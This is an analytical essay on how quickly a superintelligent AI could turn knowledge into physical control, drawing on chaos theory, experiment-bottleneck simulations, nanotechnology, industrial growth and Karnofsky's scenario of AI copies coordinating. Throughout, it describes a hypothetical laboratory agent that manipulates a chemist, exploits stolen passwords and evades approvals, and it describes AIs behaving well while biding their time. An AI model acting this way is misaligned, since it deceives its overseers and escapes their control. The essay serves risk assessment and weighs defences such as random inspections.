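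If no simulation of a person stays accurate for long enough, a superintelligence couldn't manipulate someone by trying thousands of messages on a simulation of them and sending the one that had the best effect. AI Impacts also ridicules stories in which an AI says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. Somewhere along the chain, something chaotic would make the next step unpredictable.

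But people are predictable enough for ordinary fraud. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that many people already manipulate others well without superhuman foresight. Suppose the laboratory agent is trying to get a chemist to approve a forbidden order. If its records show that she approves 98% of requests late on Friday afternoons, it can submit the order then, without predicting which of her neurons will fire.

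Chaos is a bigger obstacle to controlling somebody precisely for a long time. Another commenter found this mildly reassuring, because an AI that had to keep renewing its influence might lose it if the victim spent time away in the countryside. That may be too hopeful, since people can keep a false belief for years after last speaking to the person who taught it to them.

### Planning around chaos

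Taken too far, the argument from chaos would also prove that humans can't plan, since plans need predictions and the world is full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict for long. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and live in Antarctica, because they found the predictable parts of the world and relied on those. To show that an AI would have little advantage over people, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and the pinball calculation is no evidence of that.

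In Heninger's account of expert pinball, good players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, instead of trying to calculate what happens among the discs. Similarly, a laboratory agent that couldn't predict the outcome of an unreliable reaction might make the compound by a slower, more dependable route.

An agent can also steer a chaotic system, because the effects of small pushes grow just as small errors do. Moving the pinball by the width of an atom changes its position by centimetres twelve bounces later. Someone who could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back on course would only ever have to correct an error that had grown fivefold, rather than 240 million times. Heninger's limit therefore applies to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone.

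An AI that lost contact with a chaotic system would soon lose control of it. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew.

One commenter on the essay argued that people who react quickly to events can cancel an AI's small, clever push with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. They can also make their own choices unpredictable by basing them on random numbers that the AI can't see or influence. As a cheap safeguard, the chemistry company could roll a die to decide which orders a second chemist inspects. Even a superintelligent agent couldn't know in advance which orders to keep clean, as long as it couldn't see or influence the die. An omniscient agent would know, so an analyst who took the extreme baseline literally would reject random inspections as useless.

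How far an AI could outperform humans is a separate question from whether it could predict everything. AI Impacts compares three games. Most people learn as children to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can beat them at it. Nobody can plan far ahead while a pinball is bouncing among the discs, so a machine gains little there by thinking harder. In chess, however, the best machines have outplayed the best humans since 1997. An AI's advantage in business, politics or war depends on how much of the contest, like chess, rewards planning better than humans can.

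AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less in work with long time horizons. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people helped by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because extra intelligence is still useful where chaos reduces its value, and people do badly at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. The Swedish data is also weak evidence about machines, because it covers only the human range, and chief executives may owe their jobs partly to charisma.

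### A question that no predictor can answer

Laplace's predictor fails in a chaotic universe because its data are too imprecise. Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that if the predictor were part of the universe it predicts, it would fail even with perfect data and no chaos or quantum uncertainty.

Wolpert considers the set of all possible histories of a universe. An "inference device" is anything in that universe that somebody can set up with a question and that then gives an answer, such as a computer making a forecast, an astronomer using a telescope, or a person trying to remember something. X is the setup and Y is the answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. To infer a fact, the device must have, for every yes-or-no question about the fact's value, a setup that leads to the right answer in every history where the device has that setup.

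Now let the fact be G = −Y, the opposite of whatever the device answers. When somebody asks whether G is +1, the device is right only if

Y = −Y,

which is impossible when Y is either +1 or −1. In plain words, the question is "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong, and if it answers no, it is wrong again. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* compares this to the liar's paradox, the puzzle of whether "This statement is false" is true.

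The question can be disguised as one about the distant future. We could take every state of the universe in which the device's screen shows "yes" at noon today, and use the laws of physics to work out what each will have become in a century. We could then ask the device whether the universe will be in a state other than one of those later states when the century is up. The question is worded only in terms of how matter will be arranged, but it still depends on what the device answers at noon. The device couldn't answer correctly even with unlimited time and computing power. A programmer couldn't solve the problem by typing in the correct answer beforehand, because showing that answer on the screen would make it wrong.

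The proof assumes only that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about, that it can answer both yes and no, and that its answers are guaranteed to be correct. The proof rules out omniscience, but not a mind that is right about nearly everything.

Wolpert notes that these limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any single fact, some device might be able to infer it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that the result had always seemed pretty obvious and that Laplace probably wouldn't have disputed it, though he thought it was useful to spell out the assumptions. A chemist would probably be no safer from an agent that knew everything except the answers to contrived questions about itself.

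A version of the problem could arise in the laboratory if the chemist always did the opposite of what the agent announced she would do. The agent could still predict her correctly if it kept its forecast to itself. Most people don't behave this way, and a forecaster can often allow for the effect of publishing a forecast.

Wolpert's results about pairs of devices matter more for risk analysis. Suppose two devices, Alice and Bob, can each be set up in any way, however the other is set up. Somebody asks Alice whether Bob's answer is no, and asks Bob whether Alice's answer is yes. Alice is right only if their answers differ, and Bob is right only if they match, so they can't both be right. The same reasoning shows that no two such devices can each reliably infer, or fully control, the other.

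Two rival AIs therefore can't both be all-knowing and all-powerful. An analyst who adopts the extreme baseline has already assumed that one AI has no equal, which the forecasters disagree about. Studying competition between several advanced AIs requires a weaker assumption.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A mind's knowledge also depends on how much it can learn from the data it has. Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate this, and he illustrates it in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, each turning either brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half, astronomers have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. More pictures follow, one every ten years. From the first few, scientists work out how many dimensions the senders' space has and much of how objects move in it.

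The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity is living in a simulation on their computer. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to connect them to the senders' internet, and trick someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny self-building machines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, counting from their first conversation.

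Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit, since a single bit of data can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But that limit is very loose, because twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and a webcam frame contains far more than twenty. He thinks people shouldn't be reassured just because a limit exists.

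The computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the apple claim in detail and agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first frames. If the apple turned a little between them, the AI could infer that there are solid objects in three-dimensional space, and a third frame would let it start to think about acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly. Frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000, and greater intelligence can't extract information that the frames don't contain.

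The frames also don't contain the evidence that a theory of gravity needs. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but two falling apples don't visibly move toward each other. titotal estimates the force between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. That force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the air.

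Many other theories would fit the frames, such as that the ground pulls on everything with the same force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose there was an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. Einstein's theory is even harder to confirm, because its differences from Newton's show up in things like the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal also tricked readers who tried to find relativity in the article's pictures of an apple and some grass, which were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

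titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think Newton's theory probable and give Einstein's decent odds. Yudkowsky's sentence is more cautious, since it calls relativity a hypothesis and allows that it might not be the leading one. A mind that had already explored the mathematics of curved space could reasonably put relativity on its list, and the spaceship even resembles a thought experiment that helped Einstein find the theory. But having the right theory on a list isn't the same as knowing that it is right, and the three frames can't settle which one to act on.

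No real AI would start with so little, as titotal acknowledges. The laboratory agent can read the results of centuries of experiments, so it would lack only the facts that nobody has measured yet. Its intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed to find those, but only to a limit. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 untried catalysts works, each is equally likely to be the one, and the agent can test them in mixtures. Testing them one at a time might take 999 experiments. The agent could instead test half of them together, then half of whichever group contained the working one, and so on. It would finish in at most ten experiments, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but no strategy could guarantee an answer in nine.

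An omniscient agent wouldn't need any experiments. For an ordinary superintelligence, a lot depends on how long each of the ten takes.

### Hard calculations

Somebody can know all the relevant facts without knowing what follows from them. A beginner who knows the rules of chess has, in a sense, everything needed to work out the best first move, but nobody has worked it out. Philosophers use "logical omniscience" for the unrealistic assumption that anyone who knows some facts also knows all their consequences. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time and memory a problem requires matter to what knowledge is and are not just a practical detail.

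This suggests another way to establish limits on a superintelligence, by showing that it would need impossibly long calculations. The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to determine whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work of trying them all. Cleverer methods were much faster, but the time they needed still grew exponentially.

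The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists proposed in 1999, held that no method could avoid exponential growth in running time. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The new algorithm takes "subexponential" time, which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential.

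Many claims about what computers can't do relied on the hypothesis and lost that support at once. Someone might have argued, for instance, that no AI could plan a huge laboratory's work perfectly, because such planning includes 3-SAT as a special case and 3-SAT takes exponential time. The second premise is now false. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look.

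Subexponential time can still be impractically long. A method that needs 2^√*n* steps is subexponential, but for 10,000 choices it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. The bigger question, P versus NP, is still open. It asks whether every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning a fixed power of *n* such as *n*³, can also be solved in polynomial time. If the answer is no, 3-SAT can't be solved in polynomial time, and an argument for limits on AI could use this instead.

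Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. But he told AFP that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough and that future extensions might require stronger encryption (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). In the same article, Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the old assumption for years, said he felt vindicated.

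Even before it was refuted, the hypothesis was a poor guide to what a practical agent could do, because it concerned the worst cases of a problem. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve real examples of SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, very efficiently, though they still fail on some. An agent could also settle for a nearly optimal laboratory schedule, or replace a hard problem with an easier one that served the same purpose. The refutation somewhat supports Yudkowsky's warning against extreme confidence about an AI's limits, at least when a limit rests on a conjecture. Alan Turing proved, without relying on a conjecture, that no program can decide in general whether other programs will ever finish, and nothing found in 2026 affects his proof.

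### Reasoning without experiments

Mathematics shows how far an AI can get when it doesn't have to measure anything. A mathematician's assumptions determine what follows from them, and a program such as Lean can check each step, so an AI can find out that an argument is wrong without running an experiment. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released its models' proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a thin needle. Its models also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted that proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The proof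 is 1,147 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

People have had trouble keeping up with AI. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Lean code released with it contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code represents a correct solution. This matters for risk assessment because an AI that reasons far beyond its overseers can leave them with a conclusion they can trust and an explanation that doesn't match it.

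These results are strong evidence that human reasoning is not near the limit of what is possible, but much weaker evidence that an AI could do without observations. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air flow, but solving a famous problem about them doesn't reveal the exact state of today's atmosphere, so it doesn't extend the ten-day limit on weather forecasts. Many physicists care little about the proof for Yang–Mills theory because the theory's predictions already matched their measurements.

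Reasoning could replace some measurements, though. The laws of quantum mechanics largely determine how molecules react, and chemists run many experiments only because the calculations would take too long. With better algorithms, the laboratory agent might predict the yield of a reaction that nobody had tried. It would still have to test the solvent on the shelf to find out whether someone had left the bottle open and let water in.

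## How quickly knowledge could become physical control

Even when the laboratory agent knows how to make a compound, it still needs reagents, equipment and permission to use them, and it has to wait for deliveries, chemical reactions and busy chemists. An omnipotent AI would produce the outcome directly, without any of these steps. An AI that was superintelligent but not omnipotent could take anywhere from seconds to decades to act on what it knew, depending on what it was trying to do and how much of the necessary machinery already existed.

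### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, breaks the usual story of a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions. "Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years.

- T1: Somebody has created a superintelligent agent.
- T2: The agent already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
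- T3: If it doesn't, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns its knowledge into enough control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: With that much knowledge and control, it is competent to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses this competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

Luuk's claim is that the following combination is enough for a fast catastrophe:

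T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a.

A catastrophe could also happen slowly, or by accident if an experiment ran out of control. T5 adds almost nothing, because Luuk defines "enough" knowledge and control as the amounts that make the agent competent. The argument also depends on the implicit assumption that an agent never loses what it has gained. In the laboratory, this would mean nobody cancels a stolen password before the agent uses it. Real victims do react, which is one reason speed would be valuable to an attacker.

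The conditions allow three routes. If the chemistry company shares its site with a plant where a wrong setting could cause a huge explosion, and one password protects the settings, then a dangerous machine already exists and the agent only has to get past the password. If the agent wanted to empty the company's bank accounts instead, every step would be digital, so it could learn by trial and error at computer speed. But if its plan depended on a device that nobody had ever built, it would have to invent the device. Luuk argues that this route is slow however intelligent the agent is, because the time needed for real-world tests limits progress. This limit is called the experimental bottleneck.

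### Nine tests at two speeds

Luuk illustrates the bottleneck with a computer simulation. In its harder cases, an agent faces 100 hypotheses that might improve its position, mixed with 900 duds. The agent starts with ten of the 100 confirmed and can't test some of the others until it has confirmed the ones they build on.

Intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests next. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. A "regular" agent has β = 0.1, a superintelligent one has β = 0.9, and a perfect chooser has β = 1. A test takes one unit of time in the digital case and 100 in the physical case, regardless of which agent runs it.

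If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would succeed, the chance that the agent's next test succeeds is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*,

and the smarter agent finds its next success faster than the other by a factor of

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low).

Suppose one untried catalyst in 100 works. The regular agent succeeds in 10.9% of its tests and the superintelligent one in 90.1%, so M is about 8.3. As working catalysts become rarer, M rises towards its upper limit of β_high/β_low, which is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If every catalyst works, M is 1, because both agents succeed in every test.

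Luuk ran each case 100 times. In the rows with approvals, ten important steps also have to wait for somebody's authorization.

| Case | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect chooser | Speed-up, regular to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

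The observed speed-up of 8.9 in the physical case is just under the ceiling of nine, but this only weakly supports the ceiling because the simulated agents choose by the same rule that Luuk used to derive it. The figure of nine also assumes that an ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. Nobody knows which β describes a good human chemist, and against a "naive" agent with β = 0.009, the ceiling is 100 and the superintelligent agent is 55 times as fast.

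The gap between 902 units and 9.4 is also less informative than it seems, because it results from Luuk's choice to make each physical test 100 times as long as a digital one. Both cases take about nine tests, at 100 units per physical test and 1 unit per digital test.

The simulation is useful for thinking about particular plans. Nine tests in a row fit inside two weeks if each takes less than about a day and a half. Many reactions finish in an afternoon, so a superintelligent agent might get through nine of them within Luuk's definition of "quickly". Drug development takes longer. Luuk puts synthesis at days to weeks, toxicity testing at weeks to months, and clinical trials at years. An AI that didn't care about patients could skip the time spent protecting them, but it couldn't make a slow effect show up sooner.

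People who expect a fast takeoff also face what Luuk calls a dilemma, because they need superintelligence both to be much faster than people and to finish soon. When there are no duds, a superintelligent agent that starts with most of the knowledge finishes in 12 units, but the regular agent takes only 22, so intelligence hardly matters. Adding duds raises the speed-up to 7.5, mostly because the regular agent now wastes time, while the superintelligent one still takes about 13. A big advantage over humans therefore isn't evidence that the wait will be short. This seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. But the dilemma doesn't arise where tests are quick and the search is hard, as in looking for flaws in software.

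### Shorter, fewer or simultaneous tests

Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". An intelligent agent would obviously try to get around it.

The AI could run tests in parallel. The last section's agent needed ten rounds to find the one working catalyst among 1,000 by testing them in mixtures. With 1,000 small reactors, it could test them all in one round without having to choose well. Luuk replies that this increases the number of tests per week without making any single test shorter, and that later discoveries often depend on earlier ones. That is true, but the simulated agents can't run even independent tests at the same time. If the nine discoveries depended on each other in only three layers, testing each layer in parallel would take about 300 units instead of 902. However, the agent would need the reactors to do this, and the chemistry company has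 only six robot arms.

It could also invent a quicker test. Luuk points out that somebody has to check a new method against the old one, which takes time. Suppose the laboratory agent can develop a faster assay in the time of ten ordinary tests, and afterwards each test takes a tenth as long. If it had 100 tests left, it would finish in the time of 20, but if it had only nine left, developing the assay would take longer than running them the old way. The simulated agents confirm only 9 to 12 hypotheses each, so a better method would have little chance to save time overall in the simulation, but plenty in a long research programme. Luuk accepts that new instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

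Calculation can also replace some experiments. Luuk doubts that reasoning alone produces knowledge, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. However, an agent can act without experimental confirmation. If it thinks an untested design has an 80% chance of working, and a failure would do it little harm, it can build the design without testing it. If a failure would alert its operators, it has more reason to test first.

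Luuk's biggest omission is probably that an agent could come up with better hypotheses. Even the perfect chooser picks from a list that Luuk has written, and the number of discoveries it must make is fixed by the problem. A good chemist, by contrast, sometimes finds a three-step synthesis where everyone else was using nine steps. Luuk argues that there is little room for such cleverness, because going from β = 0.9 to β = 1 makes the agent at most 12% faster. But that limit applies only to choosing better from the given list, not to working from a shorter one.

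The approvals are similarly rigid, in that no simulated agent can forge or bypass one, though the Hugging Face incident suggests that real agents might. Luuk also concludes that approvals slow intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, since in the digital case they cut the superintelligent agent's speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8, but the regular agent loses more time in total (about 56 units, against 41).

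Luuk recommends restricting what AI systems can do and which dangerous knowledge they can reach, and requiring independent, hardware-backed approval for critical actions, before trying to limit their intelligence.

### Machines the size of molecules

Molecular nanotechnology is the physical technology that comes up most often in arguments about fast takeoff. Long before writing about AI services, Eric Drexler proposed that factory methods could work at the scale of molecules, with tiny manipulators assembling products piece by piece. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that tried to make this real, describes a factory, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into large, atomically precise objects. It could also make another factory, so the number of factories could grow exponentially.

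If machines could build copies of themselves, an AI could turn knowledge into physical control much faster. It could start with one small factory and soon have as many machines as its raw materials and energy allowed. Yudkowsky has used tiny self-replicating machines, which he called "diamondoid bacteria", as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) looks at how far the research had got. The collaboration began in the early 2000s. It hoped to complete the first three of its four steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The first step was to use a tiny tip to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave it there. Nothing at this scale works like picking up a brick and letting go. titotal compares it to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away.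 In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. A later and more detailed simulation had it succeed every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

That argument ended with experiments that didn't settle it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly doubted Drexler's ideas, agreed to run them. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface, so the team couldn't have told whether they had placed the atoms correctly. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, the collaboration faded out in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

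This is a purer example of the experimental bottleneck than Luuk's simulation. Moriarty's team had no way to get a result, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong hypotheses or waiting too long for results. A superintelligence in the same position would have had to invent a better microscope first.

titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. An advanced AI would speed this up, but by less than people expect, because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. High-quality simulations can also take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A commenter replied that this isn't long for an AI that is patient and stays undetected. Even if hands-on work made up only a tenth of the 60 years, six years would remain after the AI had done all the thinking instantly,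 unless it also found ways to do less of that work or more of it at once.

Several readers thought the investigation missed the point because it was about human researchers and explicitly assumed no intelligence explosion. titotal replied that the review had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole, and that its findings did bear on whether this one method was feasible. Commenters then argued over an analogy in which Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert tells her the boilers are fine, she says the ship will sink anyway, on a sandbar. One reader thought people should then trust Alice a little less. Another thought the boilers had only ever been an example, so the expert's answer changed nothing.

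I agree with the first reader. Yudkowsky picked nanotechnology as an especially clear example, so the problems with it should make a takeover within days seem at least somewhat less likely. They don't make such a takeover by other means seem much less likely, and nobody has shown that nanofactories made of some other material are impossible.

### Borrowing from biology

Living things already build copies of themselves from simple ingredients, as the nanofactory was supposed to do. As titotal notes, bacteria have the advantage that they exist now. Researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot against tumours in mice.

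A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that an AI could use engineered organisms as its workforce. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days and need no global supply chain. At one doubling every two days, a kilogram of organisms would become about a million tonnes in 60 days, given enough food. The commenter imagines the small creatures merging into larger ones that could build ordinary mines and factories.

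Flies do reproduce quickly, so they are a better argument for fast growth than anything in nanotechnology. But getting them to do construction work would mean designing organisms unlike anything that has evolved, and each round of testing would take as long as the organism took to grow. I know of no good estimate of how long this would take.

Disease is the biological case that needs the least industry, because infected people spread it and an AI wouldn't have to build or run anything at scale. The AI still couldn't be sure that a new pathogen would behave as predicted, and a pandemic wouldn't give it working power stations. An AI could therefore use biology to cause a catastrophe much sooner than it could replace human industry.

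### Factories that build factories

An AI could also expand its physical power with technology that already works. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He assumes no new inventions and no superintelligence.

The method uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Aluminium smelting, for example, needs electricity and ore, and aircraft factories need aluminium. From these figures, plus the machines and buildings each industry uses, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made. With American production methods from 2017, output would double about once a year. According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), this is in line with earlier estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's.

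Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are no use without extra workers. Robots would remove the second limit. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would do about $5,000 worth of work a week and pay for itself in six weeks.

However, output doubles every year only after the economy has reorganized around heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the transition and finds that energy output couldn't double within the first two years after full automation, even if all spare output were reinvested. The first doubling would more likely take four years, and the next about two. Machinery grows quickly because today's economy makes so little of it compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy grows more slowly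 because power stations are expensive and the economy already uses a lot of energy.

Better use of existing methods could bring the later doublings down to between four and eight months, by the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). For example, a robot economy might go back to the steel mills of 1947, which used more workers but less machinery for each tonne of steel. At that speed, the time it takes to build things becomes the main limit. If existing capital produces new capital at a rate *k*, but each new piece takes a time τ to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies

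*g* = *k*e^(−*g*τ).

With *k* = 2 per year and no delay, *g* is 2. A six-month delay cuts *g* to about 1.13. With that delay, making the factories twice as productive (*k* = 4) raises *g* by only about 50%, to about 1.7. Some delays have a physical minimum, since concrete has to cure. Smarter management helps, but it can't remove the waiting, as with Luuk's tests.

Commenters suggested that chips could be a bottleneck because chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the machinery an automated economy needs, but he hadn't studied them in detail. Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Part of the answer is that armies might want the output even if consumers didn't. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion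 was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

That last criticism is fair, because Binder calculates what a planner could achieve by directing investment in every industry, and real investors, regulators and voters would do worse. Economists' much lower growth forecasts needn't contradict him, since he measures physical output instead of GDP and starts counting only once machines can do all the work. On the other hand, he assumes technology stays the same even though millions of AI researchers would be trying to improve it.

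An AI would also start with very few versatile robots to control. The International Federation of Robotics counted seven thousand humanoid robots sold for industrial and professional use in 2025 (TechCentral.ie, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026). Many of them weren't doing productive work yet, because laboratories and companies had bought them to collect training data. Factories installed about 542,000 conventional robots in 2024 alone, but most such robots repeat preprogrammed motions.

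Humanoid production is growing fast from this base, although estimates differ. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives about 19,100 robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives another firm's figure of over 22,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. These sources may be counting different things.

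Even the lowest of these counts implies a doubling about every six months. If the world makes 60,000 humanoids in 2026, as WAM's source expects, reaching 100 million a year would take nearly 11 doublings, or more than five years even at the present pace. Forecasts for 2030 range from half a million to over a million a year, and Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 15 million would be plausible if demand were very strong.

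Industrial growth therefore can't drive a takeoff that lasts weeks. It could still determine who holds power a few years later, because if production doubles every year, a two-year lead means producing four times as much. But factories are hard to hide, and rivals would have those two years to copy, buy or bomb them.

### People and things that already exist

In all these routes, the AI builds its own machinery. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that it might not have to, and that it needn't be superintelligent either.

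Karnofsky's argument rests on how many AIs could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times as many workers as Intel or Google employs, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and make more copies.

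Karnofsky then asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. Most of us would worry about that, even though they had no bodies on Earth. They could pay or threaten humans to act for them, operate remote-controlled equipment and take over computer systems that other people relied on. The AIs would be in much the same position, except that their operators could switch off the servers. He thinks the AIs would find a way to get computers of their own, perhaps through human allies who nominally owned the property.

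The figure of several hundred million assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and relies on Cotra's estimates of what it costs to train and run. An earlier arrival would mean fewer copies. The argument would hold even if the figure were much too high, since a million skilled and tireless workers would still be a formidable organisation. It depends much more on the copies coordinating, which Karnofsky assumes without trying to prove. If the copies pursued different goals, or some of them reported the others, people would have allies among the AIs. Karnofsky is right that a balance of power between companies offers little protection if all their AIs are on the same side.

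His scenario is also slower than it first looks. In the version he considers most likely, companies install AIs throughout the economy over a number of years because it is profitable, and some of those AIs end up operating vehicles, factories and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly once they think they can win. In Luuk's terms, the AIs gain control slowly and with permission, and only the misuse is sudden.

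Slow adoption would delay this route, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. It would also give people years to decide which machines an AI should never be able to operate alone. But an analyst who watched only for new technology or unexplained factories would miss this route, because nothing unusual would have to happen until the end.

### How much control is enough

Luuk uses human leaders to show that a level of control people have already held was enough for catastrophe. Leaders of ordinary ability have inherited autocratic states and done enormous harm, despite understanding little about economics, public health or engineering. They controlled police forces, budgets and armies, but their physical control was far from total. They needed thousands of officials to carry out their orders, and many lost power when the officials stopped.

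The amount also depends on what the AI is trying to do. To kill a great many people, it might need only brief access to something dangerous that already exists, and it would not need a plan for afterward. Holding power is harder, because the AI would need enough money, weapons and loyal or frightened people to keep defeating whoever resists.

An AI that wanted to do without people altogether would need by far the most physical control. People mine the copper, repair the power lines and make the chips, and the world produces only tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, too few to take over those jobs. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably stop running soon afterwards. A far-sighted AI therefore has a reason to keep people alive and cooperative until it has replacements, but this doesn't protect us from an AI that doesn't care about its own survival or misjudges how much it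 depends on us.

The chemistry company has little reason to take comfort in the years that nanotechnology or robot factories would need, because its agent already has a purchasing account and six robotic arms, and only one password protects the plant next door.

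## Models of how fast AI could improve AI

A factory takes months to build, but the company that supplies the laboratory's agent can change its software overnight. If the company found a better way to train the agent, it could run the improved version on the same computers and set it to work on the next improvement. A takeoff that lasts weeks would almost certainly have to start with a loop like this, because it requires no new construction.

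Several researchers have used models from economics to study whether the loop would speed up or die away. Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed ones in 2023, for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI gradually takes over research tasks as computing power grows. He gave roughly even odds that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to all of it in less than three years. Many later models are simpler. They hold the number of chips fixed to estimate what better software could do alone. Researchers call runaway progress from software alone a software intelligence explosion.

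### Why progress might speed up or fizzle

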